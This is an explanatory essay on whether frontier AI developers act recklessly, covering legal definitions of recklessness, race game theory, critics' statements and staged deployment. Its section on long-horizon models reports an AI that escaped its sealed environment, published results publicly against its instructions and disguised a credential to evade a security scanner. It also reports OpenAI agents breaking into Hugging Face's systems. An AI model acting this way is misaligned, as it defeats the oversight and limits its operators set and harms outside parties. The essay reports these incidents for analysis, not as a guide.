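# Is the AI industry's deployment reckless or controlled? The dispute over the pace and governance of frontier development

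## What the dispute is about

A handful of companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence systems. Since about 2023, scientists, officials and some of the companies' own staff have argued over whether those companies take risks they cannot justify. Critics say the companies are developing systems faster than they can make them safe. The companies have mostly answered that they test each system, release it in steps and hold some back. The division between the two sides has become less clear, because in September 2026 the heads of several rival companies themselves asked for a slower pace.

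### Frontier models, from training to release

The dispute concerns general-purpose AI models, which the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines by their ability to perform a wide variety of tasks. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far. *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Martin, 2026) counts Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI as the top American AI companies. Meta and several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, also train large general-purpose models. Most people encounter these models as chatbots, but developers and customers increasingly run them as agents, which work through long tasks on their own by issuing commands to a computer and reading the results.

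A model usually goes through three stages: training, internal deployment and public deployment. In training, the developer fits the model to huge amounts of text and other data, then improves it with methods such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens behaviour that scores well. In internal deployment, staff use the model on the company's own code and research, often before outsiders know it exists. In public deployment, the company releases the model through an app, through a paid interface for programmers, or by publishing its weights (the numbers that make it up) for anyone to download. The company can switch off an app, but it cannot recall weights that others have copied.

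Danger can arise at any of these stages, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sorts the company's safeguards by stage: sealed computing environments during research, tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misbehaviour after release. A model may be least safe at the earliest stage because, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (2026) explains, models in development may not yet have completed their safety training. In July 2026, in an incident that involved no product launch, OpenAI agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

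Internal use has its own risks, since the model has access to the developer's code and machines. It can also start well before release. A chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives separate dates for staff access to Claude Mythos Preview and for its release. After release, the worry shifts towards how customers use the model. Martin cites an Anthropic report on users in unnamed countries who tried to use Claude for research that could aid in building biological weapons. Even a good record of careful product launches therefore addresses only part of the critics' complaint.

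### What "reckless" means

Criminal law defines "reckless" more exactly than ordinary speech, where the word is little more than an insult. Under section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962, a person is reckless if he or she "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". The disregard must also be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation, given the purpose of the conduct and what the accused knew. Negligence is the lesser fault of failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed.

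Nobody needs to be on trial for the definition to be useful. It breaks the accusation into four questions:

1. Is the risk substantial?
2. Do the developers know of it?
3. Is taking it justified?
4. Do they take due care?

To call a developer reckless in this sense, a critic must show that the answer to the first two questions is yes and the answer to the last two is no. The questions apply to the decision at the time the developer made it, so whether it later caused harm does not determine whether the developer was reckless.

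Whether a risk is substantial depends on how bad the outcome would be and how likely it is. People disagree greatly about how substantial the risk from AI is. Martin reports a warning from Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science (the work of making a model act on the aims its developers intend), then echoed the warning. There are no accident statistics from which to calculate the probability of such an outcome, so people argue from smaller incidents, tests and theory, which they weigh very differently.

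A defendant's knowledge is usually hard to prove, but in this dispute it may be the easiest thing to prove because the developers have put so much in writing. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI concedes that it does not yet know how to get safely to AI that fully improves itself. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further the same day. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on responsibly scaling at maximum speed "for much longer". These admissions concern a general danger, however, and knowing about that falls short of knowing that a particular test environment will leak.

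Hawaii's official *Commentary on §702-206* cites the Code's reporter for the view that even a substantial risk can be justified, and so not reckless, when a person takes it for a proper purpose. In the standard example, a surgeon may attempt an operation that will probably kill the patient if the patient has no safer chance. Developers argue similarly when they point to medicine, science and defence against other people's AI. Kahn quotes Pachocki's view that the need for defensive systems is the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly, and finds it circular because it offers more powerful AI as the remedy for powerful AI. The surgical comparison is also weak in one respect, because most of the people whom a frontier model might harm, unlike the patient, have not agreed to the risk.

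Much of the dispute over due care is about whom to compare frontier developers with. The Code's standard is the conduct of a law-abiding person in the same situation. The only others in a frontier developer's situation are its competitors, and if they all skipped the same precaution, comparing them with each other would excuse them all. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) instead compares them with other dangerous industries. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated use. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but treats full safety cases as a distant goal because it is hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power when each new level of capability brings surprises.

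### What "controlled" means

In this dispute, an industry is "controlled" if there are limits that can stop or change its decisions and checks that show whether those limits work. A written promise to stop is not a limit if nobody would act on it, and a barrier that nobody has tried to break gives little assurance.

OpenAI's handling of its GPT-6 Astra model is an example of a limit. The company's safety framework is a published policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This means that Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had to add stronger safeguards because of the rating, but this did not hold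 the model back for long. Kahn places the start of the rollout only days before 8 September.

Checks by outsiders are rarer. One of the most thorough so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that this had happened. Readers can therefore see what METR concluded but cannot retrace most of its reasoning.

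A deployment can be both reckless and controlled, or neither. A developer able to slow or stop a deployment could still choose to take an unjustifiable risk, and one without that ability might be unaware of the danger rather than reckless.

### Pace is one thing, governance another

How fast an industry moves and how well it is governed are separate questions, though people on all sides of the dispute tend to conflate them. Drug companies took Covid-19 vaccines from design to authorisation in under a year, and regulators still required large randomised trials. Asbestos products changed slowly over decades, while regulators did little to protect the workers who handled them.

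On 7 August 2026, OpenAI confined its Astra model to higher-security research environments because of early evidence of the model's cyber abilities. According to OpenAI's data, the computing power that went to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59.2 percent over the following week. Researchers appear to have moved their work to other models, where use rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. OpenAI describes the total as largely unchanged. The restriction worked as governance, since a finding about danger changed what staff could do with a particular model, but it barely slowed overall activity.

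Pace and governance affect each other, since a shorter gap between models leaves less time to test each one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, concludes that work on responsible AI is not keeping up with deployment. An index of how much developers disclose about their models rose from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Reported AI incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. The incident count is weaker evidence than the fall in disclosure, which companies control. It covers all kinds of AI, leans towards English-language news, and would probably rise with wider use even if the systems got no worse.

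### How the argument got here

- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months.
- July 2023: seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, gave the White House voluntary commitments on testing, security and transparency.
- May 2024: at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below stated thresholds.
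- August 2025 to January 2026: the first binding laws for developers of the most capable models began to apply, in the European Union and then in California.
- July 2026: OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the company paused some of its training.
- September 2026: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and within a day leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed.
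- November 2026: METR reported that AI was probably speeding up AI research at Anthropic.

The 2023 letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, whose signers included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, called for a public and verifiable pause, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree to it. The labs were to spend the time writing shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. No leading developer announced such a pause. Musk launched xAI that July, and three years later joined the call for a slowdown.

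In 2026 the executives proposed a milder measure, "pacing", which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance without halting development. Martin traces this preference to fatalism in the industry. On this view, somebody will build the technology sooner or later, so an indefinite pause is impractical and the best available course is to slow development enough for safeguards to catch up.

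### How fast the industry is moving

Releases now come weeks apart. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, and its *Safety* news page lists GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, under 5 November. By 20 November, the company's researchers were explaining how AI had contributed to GPT-6.2 Astra.

AI also does a growing share of the work of building AI. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026), which reports these figures, notes that researchers may simply have got better at choosing what to delegate. Performance is also uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run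 checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a 75 percent failure rate on complex programming for inference, the running of finished models.

None of this measures how much faster the models themselves are improving. METR tried to measure this and estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was 1.9 times its historical rate. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Some acceleration looks likely, and a doubling is a reasonable central guess for tasks with clear answers. It is unknown whether this extends to messier work.

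The figure matters because the trend could lead to recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems design and train their own successors. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a critic's reading of METR's result, suggests that a naive extrapolation puts that point less than a year away, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could intervene. Anthropic wrote in June that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable. According to both companies, people still set the direction of research.

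### Three positions

Critics say the developers are reckless because they know the danger is grave and keep building anyway, with safeguards they admit are incomplete. Defenders of the industry reply that deployment is gradual and overseen, and that developers test each system before release and apply what they learn to the next. A third position, which Amodei's essay brought to prominence, is that frontier development is moving too fast to be safe and that the companies should slow down together, because each fears that a rival would take advantage if it slowed down alone.

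## The case that companies are racing recklessly

Critics build most of their case from what developers and their staff have said themselves. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Developers say that the systems they are working towards could cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction.
2. They have no reliable way to control systems much stronger than today's.
3. Competition makes them carry on regardless.
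4. Nobody outside the companies can reliably stop them.
5. Therefore they are knowingly taking a substantial risk without adequate justification, which makes them reckless.

The claims about danger and control have good support, though it consists of informed judgements rather than measurements. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and says that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote, in a personal capacity, that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Both men's remarks appear in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic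 researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

Marks also says that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and because they are afraid of less responsible competitors. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has warned that "race conditions" can drive reckless decisions, Axios reports in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.

The claim that nobody can stop the companies is weaker. Critics can point to cases such as Claude Mythos 5.1, which the UK's AI Security Institute did not get to test before release, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. But binding laws now apply in the European Union and California, so the claim holds only if those laws could not stop a dangerous project in time.

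Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also requires the premise that a developer can't justify continuing by pointing to what would happen if it stopped. Many developers reject that premise. The argument also concerns future systems more than present ones. Hubinger considers today's models low risk and worries about what comes after AI starts improving itself. His 10 percent estimate is therefore relevant to the decision to keep building towards much stronger systems, but it isn't evidence that releasing a current chatbot is reckless.

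### Who makes the charge

Some critics want development halted. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue for this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its online supplement, under *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent?*, they argue that companies often profit from cutting corners. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years, and Boeing's managers played down flaws in the 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people, yet both remain very large companies. They also think that no team using anything like current methods could build a superintelligence without catastrophe, however careful it was. If they are right, better testing would not resolve their objection. Few other critics' arguments depend on such a strong technical claim, and it is hard to see how an experiment could safely settle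 it in advance.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter and grades developers in its AI Safety Index, puts more of the blame on the companies' political activity. Its founder, Max Tegmark, told Axios that they had stalled meaningful regulation for years. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place," he said.

Other critics come from inside the companies. The best known is Jacob Coxon, who spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, before publicly resigning in early September 2026. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic's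 staff understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

Testimony like Coxon's is good evidence of what people inside a company believe and how they justify their work, but weaker evidence of how likely disaster is, since the staff most worried about AI are presumably the most likely to resign over it. That objection applies less to Hubinger and Marks, who backed parts of his account without resigning. Marks added that more senior employees were more concerned. Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. It pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity and to its policy on when to slow down. None of that contradicts Hubinger, because a company can have good safeguards on its present models and still have no plan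 for later ones.

Other critics focus on harm already done. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, says Anthropic's safety work has from the start concentrated too much on future catastrophe and too little on ordinary failures of present products. People have used Claude in fraud schemes and attempts to write malware, and recently to steal Mexican government data. Families and officials have taken developers to court over harm to chatbot users. These critics have to show, for each product, that the company knew of a danger and failed to take reasonable care, but they don't have to prove anything about superintelligence. Showing such negligence would not establish that anyone is racing towards catastrophe, and a developer with an excellent record on fraud and child safety could still be reckless in the way Coxon means.

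### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers declare that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject "its reckless attempt to amass power". They acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but single it out because, in their view, it alone presents itself as a safety company and uses that reputation for commercial and political ends.

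According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the organisers charge that Anthropic warns against recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, that in February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. The signatories include Soares and Tegmark, the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

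The wide range of signers makes the statement harder to interpret. Those who want AI built faster presumably did not sign out of fear that it is coming too soon. The signers seem to share a distrust of a company that claims a special right to hold great power, and a dislike of rules that might favour it. A few also run AI companies of their own. Of the three charges, the one about investors comes closest to recklessness, because it concerns a danger that Anthropic itself has described. The other two, about broken promises and self-interest, matter mainly as evidence that the company's restraint may not last.

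Ten days after the statement appeared, Nolan published an Anthropic spokesperson's answer to the wider criticism. The spokesperson said the company had sought "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a firm can build AI carefully and still succeed, so that others compete on safety too. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

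### The race as a game

Game theory can explain why people who fear a technology would hurry to build it, without assuming that anyone is foolish or wicked. Suppose two firms each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop carefully or fast. In the table, Firm A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
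| **A is fast** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B is careful, company A gets 6 points by going fast and 5 by taking care. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by going fast and 0 by taking care. Going fast therefore gets A one more point, however much it trusts B to be careful. B is in the same position, so both go fast and get 1 point each, although they would have got 5 each if both had been careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

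The payoffs are invented, and the result depends on assuming that the firms choose only once, that they cannot make a binding agreement, that no regulator intervenes, and that a careful firm gets nothing if its rival goes fast. The payoff of 6 also leaves out the possibility that the fast firm destroys itself. If the chance of that is *q*, a firm that goes fast alone expects 6(1 − *q*), which is less than 5 once *q* exceeds one in six. Neither firm would then abandon mutual care. They could still get stuck in a race, because a firm that turned careful while its rival stayed fast would still get 0. But they would have a reason to keep an agreement if each could be sure the other would keep it too.

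*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows the same pattern with different payoffs. When each player must always be safe or always unsafe, mutual safety becomes stable only once the unsafe player's maximum risk of losing everything reaches about 51.5 percent. From there to about 92.1 percent, the players could settle into either mutual safety or mutual unsafe play, and above that mutual safety is the only stable outcome. With these payoffs, a risk that would appal most outsiders is not enough to deter the players.

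*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) is the best-known formal model of the race. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the winner avoids disaster with probability *s*. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

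Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To catch a leader whose safety level is *s*, the second team must cut its own to *s* − Δ. Winning would then be worth *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win would be worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The second team stays back only if the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader cuts safety to that level. With a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the probability of disaster is 80 percent. Halving the enmity lowers that probability to 60 percent. With the same lead and *e* at 0.2 or below, the leader can be completely safe without giving the second team a reason to catch up.

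Adding more teams increases the danger, partly because the leader is likely to have a smaller lead. If teams' capabilities are distributed uniformly at random across a range, the average gap between the top two of five teams is half the average gap between two teams. Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities.

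That last result depends on the race happening only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Restraint is harder to sustain in this model if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. The two results are compatible because knowing that a rival is close tempts a team to cut corners in a single race, but over time lets each firm check that the other is holding back.

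Fudenberg and Koh find that the firms always race when the hazard is low. At intermediate levels they may either race or hold back, and only restraint survives when the hazard is high. Starting level with safety, two firms earn at least as much by keeping pace with it as by racing if

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

Here λ is the effective rate of disaster, *g* is the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed, and α − β is the rate at which profits grow when both race. The right-hand side is therefore the profit growth they give up by slowing down. A 10 percent chance of disaster over a decade is about 1 percent a year. At that rate, even two firms in perfect agreement would do better to race unless slowing down reduced their annual profit growth by less than about one percentage point.

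So companies may race even if they judge the risk correctly. A firm that counts only its own profits treats human extinction as the end of its revenue and ignores everyone else's losses. This is good support for the critics' claim about competition, though some of the pressure would remain even if rivals cooperated. The models cannot show that real executives think this way, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about social losses would find restraint easier.

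The evidence from 2026 is mixed. When Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, the department cut its use of Claude, and OpenAI announced a deal within hours. That looks like the careful firm's 0 in the table, except that Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days, so the refusal brought some reward. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's defence of the company, including his claim that it held its Mythos model back for four months on safety grounds. Anthropic went on to list its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so a firm can evidently take some care and still succeed commercially. Neither episode shows what a firm would do if caution might permanently lose it the lead.

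### Confession or candour

A developer's warning is at most half the evidence needed to show recklessness under the *Model Penal Code*, because it shows that the developer knows of the danger but not whether it has a good enough reason to go on. Critics often treat such warnings as close to confessions, but treating every warning as proof of guilt would reward companies that keep quiet and leave the public worse informed. The prospectus is also weaker evidence than it looks, since American companies must disclose material risks before they sell shares to the public.

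Anthropic presents its warnings as candour. *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) lists "speaking honestly about risks and benefits" as a requirement of the company's founding principle. Some opponents think the warnings are dishonest. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as 404 Media reported. If Sacks is right, the critics' argument is weakened, because a company that does not believe in the danger is deceiving people about it, not consciously disregarding it. The remarks by Hubinger and Marks make his accusation less plausible, because they were speaking about their own employer as it prepared to sell shares, and what they said did not help it.

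Yudkowsky and Soares question whether the candour is consistent. They say that Amodei puts the chance of a civilisation-level catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, yet compared AI models to cars and aeroplanes when testifying to Congress. Soares gives a more recent example in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted under the name So8res (2026). When a television interviewer asked Amodei in September whether he believed AI could kill all humans, he talked about Coxon's resignation instead and then called the chance of things going wrong "not all that high". A company can hardly claim credit for frankness if it gives its gravest estimates to specialists and milder ones to everyone else.

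A company's conduct is better evidence of whether it is reckless than the tone or sincerity of its warnings. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* describes two weeks around the start of June 2026 in which both companies called for international coordination to slow AI and filed confidentially to go public. Anthropic also released its most capable public model to date. Their calls could be read charitably as a request for rules that would bind their rivals too, but a policy paper commits a company to very little, whereas going public exposes it to investors who expect growth every quarter. The warnings therefore count against the developers to the extent that they haven't changed what the developers do, though a warning that has led to a delay or a cancelled project is evidence of care.

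### "Someone else would build it"

Developers mainly answer the charge by arguing that stopping would achieve nothing. Anthropic has called its position "a calculated bet", in a passage quoted by the commenter kouteiheika on the forum Hacker News. The company reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

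"Someone else would do it anyway" is a poor general excuse. A getaway driver is not excused because the gang had another driver ready. Anthropic makes a better argument, claiming that its taking part makes the outcome safer than staying out would. If that is true, taking part could be justified, as a surgeon can be justified in performing a dangerous operation.

Whether a more careful firm reduces the risk by joining the race depends on how its rivals react. Suppose, with invented figures, that the existing developers have a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. A more careful firm joins them, with a 50 percent chance of finishing first and a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster if it does. If its rivals carry on as before, the overall risk falls to 15 percent. If they hurry in response, the benefit shrinks, and it disappears once their own risk reaches 30 percent. The model of Armstrong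 and colleagues gives reason to worry about this, because in it an extra team can raise the danger, as can enmity between teams. In that model, a firm has the strongest motive to cut back on safety in order to win when it believes nobody else can be trusted with the technology. Coxon attributes nearly that belief to Anthropic's staff.

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) believes that Anthropic's strategy is to race ahead and then use its lead for alignment research, and expects that lead to be under a month. That is very little time for a problem that Anthropic called unsolved in March 2023, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. CA23 concedes that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices and that commercial success helps it influence policy. The benefits of Anthropic's example are real but hard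 to measure, and the plan to use a lead for safety looks doubtful unless rivals also slow down.

The defence also depends on treating the race as a given, although the developers helped to create it. The *Model Penal Code*'s necessity rule excuses some harmful acts that prevent a greater harm, but people who recklessly bring about the emergency cannot use it against a charge that requires only recklessness. The companies are in a comparable position if Tegmark is right that they blocked the rules that could have prevented the race.

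Soares takes a more moderate position than his book might suggest. He is unsure whether expecting to build a technology more safely than others makes it moral to build one that threatens everyone, but he is confident that anyone who does so takes on a greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. Anthropic has taken some steps to change them. It supports what its spokesperson called a "lawful, verifiable way" for companies to pace their releases together, and Amodei has publicly asked for a slowdown. If the charge about its lobbying is accurate, the company has also opposed some laws that might have helped.

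Being more careful than the competition may not be enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks a company can be the best available choice and still fall short of what the situation requires. He expects Anthropic's approach to work if safety mainly requires competence and caring about the outcome. If the technical problem is much harder than that, he thinks the prospects are grim whichever company leads.

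## The case that deployment is gradual and overseen

Besides citing what their rivals would do, developers say that they release models in a way that keeps the danger manageable. OpenAI releases systems in steps and learns from each one, Anthropic reserves the most dangerous abilities for users it has vetted, and Amodei believes that the market rewards companies for being careful. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists outside the industry, also expect AI to change society gradually, though they are much less impressed by the companies' precautions.

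### Learning from small steps

Iterative deployment means releasing increasingly capable systems in steps, so that each release informs the next. OpenAI used staged release as early as GPT-2, a text generator it announced in February 2019. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, the company at first released only a smaller version because it feared people would use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. It published larger versions over the following months and the full model in November.

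*How we think about safety and alignment* attributes OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 to a theory the company now considers mistaken. OpenAI used to imagine artificial general intelligence as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world, which meant a developer could prepare only by treating current systems as more dangerous than they looked. It now expects a long series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. On that view, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from how people use the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Gradual release also gives society time to adapt and brings people the benefits sooner.

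Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes this account of the company's past. He says the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment. OpenAI seems to have softened its wording. The version Mowshowitz quoted in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* calls the earlier caution "disproportionate" and says the company "didn't release" GPT-2, while the current page says "outsized" and "initially didn't release".

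"Gradual deployment" can describe two different policies. A developer can release a model in stages, waiting for evidence before each one, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Or it can release each model widely and use the experience to prepare the next, which is closer to what happened with ChatGPT. OpenAI calls ChatGPT's launch a Rorschach test because people who expected AI to arrive in a sudden jump thought it harmed safety, while people who expected steady progress saw it as a chance to learn.

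OpenAI's best worked example of gradual, overseen deployment involved no public release. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company gave some staff monitored access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model soon misbehaved in ways that none of OpenAI's existing tests had caught. In one case, it was told to post results only on the company's Slack. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sealed environment, then published the results on a public website because the benchmark's rules told participants to do so. In another case, it disguised a credential to get it past a security scanner. Earlier models had usually given up when they hit such barriers.

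OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows a whole task and can halt it, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something nobody would have approved. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. OpenAI then restored limited access for staff, and several weeks later it reported no serious evasion since.

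This is good evidence that monitoring a model in use can reveal problems that testing misses. The evidence that the repairs worked is weaker, because OpenAI is its only source, there were few replays, and the company notes that a model does not always repeat a bad action in the same situation.

Critics object that a company can learn from failures only while they stay small. If one model is far more capable than the last, experience with the old one may give no warning of what the new one can do. OpenAI partly concedes this, describing lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive for later ones. Some harms also cannot be undone. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results its model had published, but other people had already copied the technique, a faster way to train a small language model, and six later record-setting entries in the same competition cite it. That technique is harmless,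 but the recipe for a dangerous virus would be just as hard to withdraw.

Internal use gives critics their strongest argument. OpenAI says in its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype it never intended to release, and that the models involved ran without the cyber safeguards it uses in its products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the prototype as comparable in scale to the released model GPT-5.6 Sol. However carefully OpenAI stages its launches, customers could not have warned it about this prototype because they had never used it.

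OpenAI responds by applying the same method earlier and more narrowly. If a model's risks come to outweigh its benefits, the company says it may test the model in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release only the tools the model helped make. Its own staff start with limited, monitored access, and the company can still pause. This is sensible, but OpenAI is conceding a good deal to Brundage, since a small group of users and a company willing to stop were what helped in the July case. The approach also depends on the first trial taking place somewhere secure, yet OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems in the same month that the company published its account.

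The promise to give society time to adapt has become harder to keep now that new models arrive weeks apart instead of about once a year.

### Access matched to risk

Anthropic's handling of its Mythos models is the clearest case of a developer holding back its strongest system while letting some people use it. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The general-purpose model could beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Within a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million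 times.

Anthropic attributes these skills to the model's general strength in coding and reasoning, so a developer probably can't build a model that codes as well without them. The same skills can help attackers find flaws to break in through, or help defenders find and repair them first. Anthropic expected other developers, some of them perhaps less careful, to have similar models before long, and wanted defenders to have a head start.

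Anthropic therefore gave Mythos Preview to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million worth of use. Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available, but hoped to offer models of that class widely once it could block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to test new safeguards on a less risky model first. Simon Willison, an independent developer who was not among the partners, thought the restriction was a reasonable trade-off.

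By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of which run or supply essential services such as power, water and healthcare. The company said the bottleneck had moved to checking, reporting and repairing the flaws. That reduces the value of the head start, because users aren't protected until they install the repair. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

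One week later, and nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable and the new Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable, separate AI systems called classifiers examine each request. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing model, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is notified. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Anthropic released Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted, to the Glasswing partners.

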